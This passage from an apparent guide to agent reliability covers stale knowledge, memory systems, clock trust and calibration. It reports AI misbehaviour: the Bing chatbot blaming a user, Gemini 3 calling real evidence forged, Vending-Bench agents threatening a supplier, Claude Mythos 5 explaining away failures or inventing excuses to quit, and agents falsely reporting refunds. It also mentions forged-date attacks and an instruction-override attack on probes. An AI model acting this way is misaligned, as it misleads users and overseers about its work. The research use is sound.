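The estimate also depends on which cutoff date the agent counts from. OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120B in August 2025, 13 months after the model's stated cutoff, which would leave an 81% chance that a given office-holder was still in place. Counting from the measured cutoff of September 2023 gives 23 months and a 68% chance.

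Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tested the formula on 1,342 facts about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organizations and owners. For each fact, they calculated the rate from changes recorded before the model's cutoff. They scored the results by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen outdated fact above a randomly chosen current one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The formula scored 0.71 on facts that had changed before. It scored 0.5 on facts with no recorded change, because with a rate of zero it always predicts that nothing will change. An agent can avoid this by using the average rate for similar facts, such as all heads of government.

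Measures based on the model's confidence or on signs that its answer was correct scored only 0.49 to 0.56. A model can repeat an outdated answer as confidently as a current one, so an agent that checks only the answers it is unsure about will miss many stale beliefs. A simple classifier that Elbadry and colleagues trained on the models' internal activity scored 0.80 to 0.93. When only 20% of the answers could be checked, the classifier found 63% of the outdated ones and the formula found 49%. But unlike the formula, which any agent can use, the classifier needs access to the model's internals, and Elbadry and colleagues tested it only on models with up to 9 billion parameters.

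A constant rate is a poor assumption when changes follow a calendar. A president halfway through a fixed term is unlikely to leave office next month, but the old name is probably wrong the day after a scheduled handover. An agent that knows of such a date should use it instead of the average rate. Whether it should then look up the answer also depends on how much effort a search takes and how much harm a mistake would do.

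### Two disputes about the year

In February 2023, a Reddit user asked Microsoft's new Bing chatbot where the film *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing. *Bing* (Willison, 2023) reproduces the conversation. The chatbot answered that the film wasn't out yet and was due on 16 December 2022. When the user asked for today's date, it correctly gave 12 February 2023. The user then pointed out that 2022 was already over, and the chatbot changed its answer, saying that the date was 12 February 2022 and the film was ten months away.

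The user replied that their phone showed 2023. The chatbot suggested that the phone had the wrong settings or a virus, and later accused the user of trying to deceive it. According to a leaked copy of its instructions, its internal knowledge dated from "some point in the year of 2021" and web searches would bring it up to date. The conversation comes from screenshots a user posted, but Willison considered them genuine because they matched other people's experiences.

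The chatbot had the current date, 12 February 2023, and the film's release date, 16 December 2022, which were enough to show that the film was already out. It should have kept the current date fixed and revised its belief that the film was unreleased. Instead it kept the outdated belief, changed the date to fit, and blamed the contradiction on a faulty device and a dishonest user.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had a similar dispute with Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) recounts that he tried the model the day before its release and it would not accept that the year was 2025. By Karpathy's own account, when he showed it articles and images from 2025, it accused him of making them with generative AI and pointed to small details in search-result thumbnails as signs of forgery. Karpathy then noticed that he had left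 the model's Google Search tool off. When he turned it on, the model searched the web and accepted that he had been right.

Karpathy suspected that he had an earlier version of the model with an outdated system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). But even a correct date in the system prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will treat it as the current date. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, the system prompt gave the right date, 18 November 2025, and the model's reasoning referred to it as an "implied future date".

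The model had some reason to be cautious, because all of Karpathy's evidence came from one person who could have faked it. The search results were more informative because Karpathy didn't control them. Still, a date after the cutoff was weak evidence of forgery, because a model in use will always see such dates, whether or not anyone is deceiving it. An agent made the same mistake in 2026 when it took a 2026 date as proof that its surroundings were staged.

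### When the model knows the newer fact but prefers the older one

An outdated answer doesn't always mean that the newer fact is missing from the model. A June 2026 study by Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, examined *parametric temporal conflict*, in which a model has learned both an old fact and its replacement but favors the old one by default. ("Parametric" refers to the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it learned in training.)

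The researchers collected 8,746 changes of office-holder from Wikidata, a public database, covering heads of state and government, company chiefs, chairpersons and sports coaches. They asked four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters who holds each post and, separately, who held it as of a date after the change. For each question, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the old and new names. They excluded cases where a model gave the new name too little probability even when the question included the date, since the model might never have learned of the change.

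In 4% to 10% of the remaining cases (depending on the model), models favored the old name when asked the plain question and the new name when asked the dated one. An agent that answers thousands of questions would meet such cases often. Adding only a short date before the plain question made the models favor the new name in 61% to 81% of these cases. An instruction to give the most up-to-date fact, without a date, did so in only 15% to 42%. Hossain and colleagues also copied a model's internal state at a single layer from the dated question into the plain one. This changed the preferred name in 72% to 85% of cases, so the new fact was evidently in the model.

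The 61% to 81% isn't a success rate for ordinary questions, because the researchers used only cases in which a dated question had already worked and chose dates when they knew the new person was in office. They also compared only two names. When the models wrote freely, none of the methods reliably produced the new name. Stating the date also can't supply a fact that the model never learned.

Hossain and colleagues also trained a detector to recognize these conflicts from the model's internal activity, but its AUROC was only 0.47 to 0.66, close to guessing. Elbadry and colleagues got better results on a different task, detecting facts that had changed after the cutoff. The conflicts that Hossain and colleagues studied involve changes that the model had already learned about. Since an agent can't tell which questions are affected, it should include today's date in every question whose answer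 may have changed, which adds only a few words.

### Which clocks to trust

An agent that relies on the date gives attackers a reason to forge it. A false date in the past can make an expired quote or a cancelled authorization look valid, while one in the future makes sound records look stale. Suppose the agent confirmed a supplier's bank account a year ago. At a rate of 0.06 changes per year, there is a 94% chance that the supplier hasn't changed it. If a forger convinces the agent that another three years have passed, the agent's estimate drops to 79%, and it will more easily believe a forged notice of a new account.

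A false date can also change how a model describes its own knowledge. Qian and colleagues asked GPT-5 to predict past financial figures, such as the US inflation rate for June 2023, from a list of options. It could mark each answer as already known or as a prediction. Without a stated date, it marked 39% of the outcomes as already known. When told to assume that the date was just before the outcome, it marked only 1% that way, but its accuracy hardly changed, from 76% to 75%. The model was still using what it had learned but now labelled it a prediction. An agent's statements about what it knows are therefore unreliable once it has accepted a false date.

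How far an agent can trust a clock depends on who can set it. The operator's own computer clock is usually the best choice, provided it synchronizes with a time server and no outsider can change it. A time server is a good second source if the agent contacts it over a connection that verifies the server's identity. The two should agree to within seconds, and a forger would have to tamper with both. The date in a system prompt is as trustworthy as the operator who wrote it, but it may be stale unless software updates it automatically.

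Dates in emails, invoices and web pages are weak evidence because whoever writes them can put any date. A timestamp that the operator's own mail server adds when a message arrives is better evidence because the sender doesn't control that server. It shows when the message came in, but not whether its contents are still current.

The agent can also compare a clock with its estimate from the training cutoff, though this can only rule out dates that are too early. For the agent running on Claude Fable 5, a clock that shows March 2027 is plausible. One that shows 2024 must be wrong, because the model's training data includes events from 2025. One that shows 2035 could be right if someone has kept an old model running, so the agent should check it against another clock.

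## Checking whether a document or a stored memory is out of date

When a document contradicts an agent's belief, the document may be older than the belief. Suppose a supplier changed banks in March and the agent confirmed the new account by phone. In June, the agent finds a supplier form in a shared folder that lists the old account number. The form is genuine and was correct when the supplier filled it in. If the agent treats the form as newer information, it will replace the correct account number with the old one and send the next payment to a closed account.

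An agent needs to know whether a document's claim still applies, but the document's date shows at best when someone wrote it. A five-year price agreement signed in 2023 is still binding in 2026, while last month's price list is out of date if a new one took effect yesterday. The date can also mislead, as when a clerk exports an old supplier form as a new PDF and the file has today's date but the old account number.

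### Outdated documents that overturn correct answers

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) measured how often a genuine but outdated document makes a model abandon a correct answer. They collected 317 reversals, cases where a once-correct answer is now wrong, and checked them against dated official sources. The reversals cover medicine (87), law (100), software (60) and platform policy (70). A typical one is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, which ended four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies.

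The researchers first asked each model a question without a document. If the model answered correctly, they asked again with one outdated document in the prompt and counted how often the answer became wrong. With a neutral heading that gave only the document's year, 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's correct medical answers and 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's became wrong. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, the figures rose to 66% and 75%.

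Stronger models were not safer from outdated documents. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions in each field correctly on its own, but showing it a single outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. The effect was smaller in law (12 of 46), software (2 of 18) and platform policy (2 of 15), though these samples are small.

Ignoring documents wouldn't solve this problem, because a current document can correct a model's mistakes. When the researchers supplied the current medical document instead, each of the six open models they tested gave the current answer to at least 86 of the 87 questions, including nearly all of those it had got wrong on its own. The models mostly followed whichever document they received.

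To test whether models take dates into account, Ahmed and colleagues chose 50 reversals for which official sources show when the old recommendation stopped applying. They gave each model the same old document, question and answer options twice, changing only the question's stated date from before that point to after it. Qwen2.5-72B switched from the old answer to the current one in 6 of the 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 7.

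The researchers then added a sentence stating when the recommendation stopped applying. Qwen now switched in all 50 cases and Llama in 47. When a small table gave the same information instead, Llama also switched in all 50. Smaller versions of both models improved much less.

Dates alone produced a weak result partly because they don't give the model enough information. If guidance changed in 2023, a model can't infer this from a document dated 2019 and a question dated 2026 unless it learned of the change in training. An agent that finds an old document should therefore check whether there is a date when the document's claim stopped applying, and include any such date in the prompt.

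A general suspicion that a document is old helps less. In a separate test, Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. When the prompt told it to follow the document, it still gave the outdated answer to 32 of 53 questions that it could answer correctly without a document. If an agent establishes that a document is out of date, removing it from the prompt is safer than leaving it there with a warning.

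### Memories that go stale without a contradiction

An agent's notes can go out of date without anyone announcing a change. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant that they enjoy cycling to work every day. Months later, the user mentions breaking a leg playing basketball and asks how to recover. The user doesn't mention cycling this time, but the assistant should no longer suggest it when planning next week's commute.

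STALE contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark implicitly invalidates an earlier one, with both placed in chat histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In some, the two remarks concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In others, a change in one fact undermines a belief about another, as in the broken leg example.

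Each scenario comes with three kinds of question. The first is a direct question about whether the user still cycles to work. The second is a request that assumes the old situation still holds, such as one for a bike maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The third is an ordinary request that mentions neither remark, such as one for a commute plan for this week. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of all questions correctly.

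| Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct answers | Both remarks concern the same fact | A change in one fact undermines another |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 92% | 69% |
| Question that assumes the old situation | 30% | 14% |
| Ordinary request | 71% | 55% |

The model usually recognized an outdated belief when asked about it, but rarely objected when a question assumed the belief was still true. Workplace instructions often contain such assumptions. For example, "Pay the supplier to the usual account" assumes that the account is still the right one.

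Most of the memory systems that Chao and colleagues tested scored below 10%. The best existing one, LightMem, scored 17.8%. It retrieved the newer remark for 68% of the ordinary requests, but 79% of its answers to those requests were still wrong. The problem began when the newer remark came in. LightMem found the older remark among the three closest notes in 60.5% of cases, but it marked only 3.3% of these older notes for an update. It therefore kept both versions with nothing to show which was current.

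### Which version reaches the model

When a store holds several versions of a fact, the agent's answer depends on which ones the memory system retrieves. Many systems choose the notes whose wording is most similar to the question. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this on 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as the cyclist Peter Sagan's team. A store might hold one note that Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe and a later one that he rides for TotalEnergies. Both match the question "which team does Sagan ride for now?" about equally well. On the 468 facts used for the final results, similarity search ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time.

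An easy fix is to put the newer of the two most similar notes first. This raised the share of questions with the current fact in first place from 46% to 92.5%. But a model also reads the notes further down. When Murshed gave Qwen2.5-14B the top five notes without their dates, the fix lowered its accuracy from 56% to 33%. GLM-4.6's accuracy rose from 61% to 68%.

A further comparison confirmed that the notes ranked below the first were responsible. Two versions of the memory system returned the same first note for every question, but only one had removed outdated notes from the store. Qwen answered 98% of the questions correctly with that version and 33% with the other.

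With the newest-first fix, adding the year to each note raised both models to about 95%, and the system that kept every version did at least as well. Dates had made little difference in the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, probably because the models there saw only the old document. In StaleBench, the models usually saw the old and new versions together and could compare the years.

Dates help in this way only if they are right. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In one scenario, the agent has to find the room for a meeting. An official calendar gives Room B, but an outdated note in the agent's memory gives Room A. Across such scenarios, the smallest model followed a plain outdated note 19% of the time, and the three larger ones almost never did. In the most misleading version, which made the note look newer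 than the calendar entry, the smallest model followed it 63% of the time and the largest always did.

A date one day later than the calendar's was enough to cause most of this effect in the larger models. They also read dates more accurately than the smaller ones, which may be why a wrong date misled them more. An official-sounding source had a much weaker influence. All four models are small by current standards, so the results may not apply to the models behind most office agents.

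When the note was the only source, all four models followed it at least 92% of the time, unsurprisingly, since they had nothing to compare it with. Documents also misled the models. When Hu and Ramachandran presented the same wrong information as a document, the three smaller models followed it more often than when it was a stored memory, and the largest followed it about equally often.

An old fact can get a new date by accident. If an agent summarizes its notes every month and stamps each summary with the current date, a bank account that it last confirmed two years ago will look recently confirmed. The agent should therefore store the date it last confirmed a fact separately from the date it last saved the note.

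### Ranking by recency

Systems can deal with outdated information when they retrieve it or when they store it. Ranking by recency happens at retrieval and is the easiest method to add, because the system only has to sort what it finds.

Ahmed and colleagues tested a version that gives equal weight to a document's similarity to the question and its recency, with a small bonus for wording that indicates a replacement. Each search included one current document and two outdated ones. With correct dates, the method reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. Without dates it made little difference, and with wrong dates it never chose the current document.

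The method also does worse on facts that have changed more than once. In StaleBench, it put the current version first for 97% of the facts with two versions, but for only 53% of those with three or more. The system sorts only two notes, so the newest version can't come first if it isn't one of them.

Even when every date is correct, the newest document may not be the one that applies. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, point out that old constraints can still apply. A new brochure with higher prices doesn't cancel an existing five-year price agreement. An agent that ranks documents by recency will also favor a forged update with a recent date.

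### Marking superseded facts when new ones arrive

A system can instead check its older notes whenever new information comes in. For simple facts, replacing the old value works well. In *TEPA* (2026), which tested single facts that change, this method gave 89% correct answers, compared with 58% for a memory that kept everything and 51% for one that relied on recency.

Chao and colleagues built a more careful version, CUPMem, for the silent changes in STALE. When a remark comes in, a language model reviews the older notes it might affect, including notes on related subjects. The model then keeps, retires or replaces each note, or marks the current state as unknown. The last option suits the broken leg, because the user can't bike to work but hasn't said how they will get there. CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68%. It scored 78% and 75% for the two types of scenario on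 questions that assumed the old situation, where GPT-4o-mini alone had scored zero. It scored only 32% and 43% on ordinary requests.

Before the system can mark an old note as out of date, it has to recognize that the new one is about the same fact, and similarity is a poor guide to this. "The timeout is 1800 seconds" and "the timeout is 3600 seconds" are nearly identical sentences that contradict each other. In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, Yadav (2026) compared 98 pairs of statements and found that contradictions were on average slightly more similar to the original than restatements were.

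Matching by name works better as long as the name is always written the same way. In StaleBench, a system that replaced notes by exact name put the current fact first for 97% of questions when every note contained the full name. The share fell to 17% when later notes used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard. An agent that pays invoices should therefore file bank details under a fixed supplier number.

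The search also has to use the marks that show which facts are outdated. Murshed found that Graphiti, a widely available memory system, correctly marked 157 of 179 outdated facts, but its default search ignored the marks. That search put the current fact first for 35% of questions, compared with 83% when it gave priority to facts still marked as valid.

Deleting old notes is riskier than marking them as outdated, because if a new statement is matched to the wrong note, deletion destroys a correct fact. Murshed rebuilt ERASE, a published method in which a language model edits or deletes stored facts as new ones come in. With Qwen2.5-14B, the rebuilt version deleted facts about people the new statement didn't mention. For 13% of the questions, the results no longer contained any version of the fact.

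### Validity intervals

Yadav's system, MemStrata, records each fact's validity interval, the period during which the fact is true. It stores the fact as a subject, a relation and a value, such as "supplier 4471", "bank account" and the account number. If a different value arrives for the same subject and relation, the system gives the old value an end date, links it to its replacement and searches only current values from then on.

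Yadav tested MemStrata on changes in software projects, such as new settings and renamed functions, where the wording didn't show which version was newer. When the model had to answer, it gave the outdated value in 15% to 40% of cases with ordinary retrieval and 0% to 3% with MemStrata. But Yadav develops MemStrata, and each test had only 20 to 30 cases with one clearly stated value. On messier sentences, the share of changes MemStrata extracted correctly dropped from about 97% to about 44%.

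Intervals are especially useful for attribution because they preserve the old record. Databases have long distinguished the time when a fact was true from the time when someone recorded it. If the agent stores both, it can check later whether the supplier's old account number was correct when the agent recorded it. A system that overwrites the number loses that evidence. In StaleBench, keeping retired facts took about twice as much storage as deleting them, with no loss of accuracy when the system matched facts well.

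An interval is reliable only if its dates are correct, and often nobody states when a fact stopped being true. In Yadav's tests, the system treated whatever arrived later as newer. This fails for the old supplier form that turns up in June. Murshed tested several methods with the dates or the order of arrival scrambled. The table gives the share of questions for which the current fact came first.

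| Method | Everything correct | Dates scrambled | Order of arrival scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 46.4% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Newest date first | 92.5% | 48.4% | 92.5% |
| Latest arrival replaces the old fact | 97.2% | 97.2% | 47.2% |
| New fact replaces the old one only if its date is later | 97.2% | 48.8% | 97.2% |

Marking old facts as invalid by order of arrival gave the same results as replacing them. When both the dates and the order were scrambled, every method did about as badly as similarity search. An agent should therefore choose a method according to whether it can trust the dates or the order of arrival. If old documents often arrive late but their dates are reliable, the agent should compare dates before it invalidates or replaces a stored fact.

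Outdated information that arrives late is also harder to notice when the system overwrites stored facts, because the agent is left with one outdated note and no second version to contradict it.

### Checking again before use

None of these methods catches every silent change in advance, so an agent should also check a memory just before acting on it. Xiong and colleagues designed TRACE for agents that rejoin a team after an absence. In their example, an agent leaves with a complete travel plan. While it is away, its teammates replace the hotel, and the railway changes the departure time. When the agent returns, TRACE compares each of the agent's memories with what has changed and lets the agent use only those that still hold.

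The TRACE paper adapted the STALE scenarios in which one change undermines another belief. Gemini 3 Flash scored 89% with TRACE and 70% with the best alternative tested on that model. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 55.2% in the original STALE test because the setups differed. On a smaller set with a Qwen model, CUPMem scored 81% and TRACE 59%, but CUPMem used about four times as many tokens. TRACE gave no consistent benefit when the updates were explicit, since ordinary memory systems already handled those.

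A larger model or memory may not be enough to solve the problem. Neither closed the gap in *Supersede* (2026), a study of how agents track updates.

Before paying a supplier, the agent can check when it last confirmed the supplier's bank account and read everything it has received about the supplier since then. A message about the supplier merging with another company is a good reason to mark the account as unknown and confirm it before paying, even if the message doesn't mention a bank.

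## Checking whether the agent itself made the mistake

Before an agent concludes that a supplier has changed banks or that someone has forged an invoice, it should check whether its own record was ever right. It can do much of this alone, because it usually has a log of what it read and did. It should look for three kinds of error.

The model may have learned something false in training. For example, if it learned that a country's account numbers have 18 digits when they have 20, it will reject correct ones.

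The agent may also have made a slip, misreading correct information or drawing the wrong conclusion from it. For example, it may have copied an account number from the next row of a table or mistaken euros for dollars in a tool's output.

Finally, the surprise may be a side effect of something the agent did earlier. Suppose a folder holds twelve unpaid invoices at 9 a.m. The agent runs a command to delete duplicates, which also deletes three genuine invoices whose amounts match others. At noon the agent finds nine invoices and concludes that a colleague has dealt with three. The folder did change after 9 a.m., but the agent caused the change, and the remedy is to restore the files and fix the command, so it is more useful to count this as the agent's own error.

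The mistake may have happened many steps before the surprise, since errors carry over from step to step. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* sorts agents' errors by whether they arise in reasoning, execution, perception, memory or communication with other agents. Side effects also become harder to track as a job goes on. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested whether agents that carry out physical tasks can judge their own progress, and found that their judgments became more biased during the run. This is probably because the agent later has to check both whether its latest action worked and whether everything it achieved earlier still holds.

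### Measuring calibration

An agent's confidence helps with attribution only if it matches how often the agent is right, which is called calibration. Suppose an agent gives 200 answers at 90% confidence and 150 of them are right. It was right 75% of the time, so it was overconfident by 15 percentage points. Getting 15 out of 20 right would be weaker evidence of overconfidence, because an agent that really is right 90% of the time would score that low or lower about 4% of the time by chance. It would almost never get only 150 out of 200.

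Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, review the usual measures. The expected calibration error sorts answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / n) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in group k and n is the total. Suppose the same agent also gives 100 answers at 60% confidence and 60 are right. That group has no gap, so the ECE is (200 × 15 + 100 × 0) / 300, or 10 percentage points.

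An agent that is right 75% of the time and always states 75% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help it choose which answers to recheck. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and a constant confidence scores only 0.5. The Brier score reflects both calibration and this separation. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The 200 answers at 90% confidence score 0.21, and would have scored 0.19 if the agent had stated 75%.

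### What an error rate does to attribution

In the invoice example, the agent assumed that 1% of its records had been wrong from the start. Suppose it now phones the suppliers behind 300 records and finds 9 wrong, a rate of 3%. The table shows the effect, with everything else unchanged.

| | Real change | Own error | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different account number, 1% of records wrong | 79% | 14% | 7% |
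| Different account number, 3% of records wrong | 62% | 32% | 5% |
| Demand to pay today as well, 1% wrong | 30% | 5% | 65% |
| Demand to pay today as well, 3% wrong | 27% | 14% | 59% |

An agent that is 99% confident in its records when 97% are right assumes an error rate of 1% when the real rate is 3%. That two-point gap matters a great deal after a mismatch, because the agent is then comparing its own error with other rare causes, and it will underestimate the relative odds of its own error by a factor of three. The agent should therefore use an error rate it has measured, preferably on similar records. For example, account numbers it typed from blurred scans probably have a higher error rate than those it imported from a database.

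### Why models guess

Training can encourage a model to sound surer than it should. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that models guess because training and tests reward guessing over admitting doubt. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. If wrong answers lost a point, the same guess would average −0.8 points, and guessing would beat "I don't know" only when the chance of being right was above 50%. Developers can also reward calibrated confidence directly, as Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) did in *The Confidence Dichotomy*.

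Even perfect calibration wouldn't remove all false beliefs. Lin and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Kalai and Vempala that a calibrated language model must sometimes make up facts of the kind that appear only once in its training data.

### Stated confidence

The simplest way to find out how confident a model is would be to ask it. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were approximately calibrated on multiple-choice questions when prompted suitably. Lin and colleagues point out that, in the same study, later training on human feedback could make the models overconfident.

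Agents do much worse on longer tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent running on the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the probability that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Share actually correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
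| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates also barely separated good solutions from bad ones, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58. Newer models have since replaced all three models. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that every model it tested overestimated its success on short programming tasks. Successive Claude models were less overconfident, but GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

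An agent's confidence can also become less accurate during a run. Lin and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer 300 questions by searching for articles, and asked it at every step how likely it was to succeed. Its estimates were about 25 percentage points too high in the early steps and 61 points too high in the late ones, though there were only 13 late estimates. In simulated household tasks, two smaller models reported an average confidence of about 85% at their first wrong step. Only 8% to 10% of the runs with a wrong step still succeeded. As with stale beliefs, rechecking only the low-confidence steps would have missed most of these mistakes.

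The kind of tool also affects how confident an agent is in its wrong answers. In a pilot test with a 3-billion-parameter model, Xuan and colleagues compared the model's confidence in its wrong answers with and without tools. On one set of factual questions, average confidence rose from 88% without tools to 95% in a version trained to use web search. On competition mathematics, it fell from 97% to 87% in a version trained to run code. Code that crashes or gives an impossible result exposes a mistake, whereas a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant. An agent should therefore not become more confident merely because it has searched.

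### Agreement between repeated samples

A system can also run the model several times and check how often the answers match. Differences in wording get in the way, since "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues used in 2024 to detect made-up answers, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

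Here pᵢ is the share of answers with meaning i. The entropy is 0 if ten answers all mean the same thing and 1 bit if they split evenly between two meanings. Lin and colleagues note that entropy is harder to apply to actions, because whether two actions are equivalent depends on the task. For example, two different searches may be equivalent, but two payments that differ by one digit are not.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that agents were correct more often when their repeated runs were consistent, and that runs began to diverge as early as the second step. But agreement is weak evidence when a model makes the same mistake every time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined 265,000 sampled answers to hard science and mathematics questions and found only a weak link between agreement and correctness. Agreement was least reliable for the most advanced model,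 which was overconfident.

In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) compared how well several signals ranked successful runs above failed ones in agents that use tools. They tested five models on four sets of customer-service and other multi-step tasks.

| Signal | Extra work | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities the model gave to the words of its actions | None | 0.63 |
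| The model's own assessment of the finished run | One more call | 0.69 |
| Similar final messages across runs | Three more runs | 0.60 |
| Similar actions across runs | Three more runs | 0.71 |
| Same outcome across runs, as judged by another model | Three more runs and three judgments | 0.69 |

These averages overstate how well the signals work, because they use the best version of each signal for each model and set of tasks. No signal was reliable across all models and tasks. On telecom tasks, where GPT-4o mini succeeded only 11% of the time, the outcome comparison scored 0.34, worse than guessing. The judge was therefore mostly comparing failed runs with other failed runs. For most agents, one assessment of the finished run is the most efficient check, and extra runs make sense mainly when a mistake would be serious.

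### Internal probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether the model's output is wrong. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on 18 open models, each making 750 single tool calls. The probes mostly scored above 0.80, and those on the largest models scored about 0.06 higher than those on models with around 8 billion parameters. Many also scored above 0.75 on kinds of error absent from their training examples. They could catch a call with a plausible but wrong value, such as another supplier's account number, which ordinary software checks miss because the number has the right format.

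Probes may fail when someone interferes with the agent. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, trained probes on normal runs of three small models, then tested them under attack. Under one attack that overrode the agent's standing instructions, the probe on a 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.43, which means it tended to rate wrong actions as safer than right ones. A much simpler measure, how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next words, scored 0.76. The other comparisons showed no statistically clear difference. Still, if manipulation is possible, a low error score from a probe is poor evidence that the agent didn't make the mistake itself.

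### Blaming the outside world

An agent can excuse its own failure by attributing it to something else. The Vending-Bench agents that reported a crime or threatened a supplier had made the mistake themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic published a scan of training episodes for *biased reasoning*, in which a model recognizes a constraint, argues its way to a convenient conclusion and violates the constraint. A language model flagged 1.7% to 3.4% of Claude Mythos 5's training episodes, depending on the stage.

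In 10.5% of the flagged episodes, Mythos 5 explained away a failure. In one episode, it couldn't work out why a software test was failing and dismissed the failure as an unrelated "flake", meaning a test that sometimes fails even though nobody has changed the code. In another 18.6%, the model made up an excuse to give up, such as declaring a task impossible.

The explained-away failures make up only about 0.2% to 0.4% of all episodes. The scan doesn't show how often the model attributed failures to outside causes in general, or how often it was right to do so, since some tests are flaky. But an agent can check such an explanation with a few reruns. If a flaky test fails in 5% of runs, the chance of three failures in a row is 1 in 8,000. If the test keeps failing on the new code and keeps passing on the code from before the agent's changes, the agent almost certainly caused the failure.

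### Three checks in order

The agent should first reread its action log, because this takes little effort and changes nothing. It should find the source of the disputed belief and list every action that could have affected it. For the invoice, that means finding the document from which the agent took the account number and any later command that edited the supplier's record. In the folder example, the log would show the command that deleted the three invoices.

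The agent should rely on what its tools returned, not its own summaries. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 customer-service runs by eight families of models. In one run, an agent told a customer that it had refunded $686 to their card, but the database contained no such refund. False claims like this occurred in nearly half of the failed airline and retail runs, but in only 3% of the failed telecom runs. The simulated telecom customer could check the result, though other differences between the tasks may also have contributed to the lower rate. In a second set of tasks, agents often read data without changing it and then reported success. An agent should therefore look for the specific action that would have made the change and check that the change is there.

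Next, the agent should repeat the doubtful step if this does no harm. It can safely reread a scan, but repeating a payment would pay the supplier twice. A different result suggests that the agent made a mistake or that the source has since changed. A matching result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the agent can make the same mistake twice. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent misread a number, 30% of misreadings recur, and correct readings always repeat. A matching second reading then lowers the chance of an error to about 3%. More repeats may not lower it further, because a digit blurred enough to mislead the agent twice will probably mislead it again.

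Repeating a single step also misses earlier mistakes. When Bouchard and Chauhan kept the history of GPT-4o mini's airline runs fixed and resampled only the next action, agreement among the samples predicted whether the run succeeded with an AUROC of at most 0.59. Small differences between samples can also be meaningless. In *Consistency Is Not Correction*, Sethi (2026) found that identical requests to solve one mathematics problem produced different answers, even with the setting that should remove randomness.

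If the cause is still unclear, the agent should have a new copy of the model redo the reasoning in a fresh context. The copy should get the original documents and tool results but not the earlier conclusion, which could bias it. In one of the 2026 incidents that Anthropic investigated, fresh copies of a model read the evidence far more accurately than the model had during its run.

The new copy's estimates depend on its instructions. When Kaddour and colleagues told reviewers to look for bugs, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. In one task, the ordinary reviewer gave a faulty one-line fix an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer looking for bugs gave the fix 25%, because it noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered estimates for good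 and bad solutions about equally, so it made the model more cautious without helping it tell them apart.

Reviewers also need access to the actual records. Advani gave five models several kinds of instructions for judging whether customer-service agents had finished their tasks. None scored above 0.65, largely because they took a confident closing message as evidence of success. Removing that message did not solve the problem.

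A second attempt can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Sethi gives the average gain in accuracy for each answer that the system replaces:

gain = er − (1 − e)h

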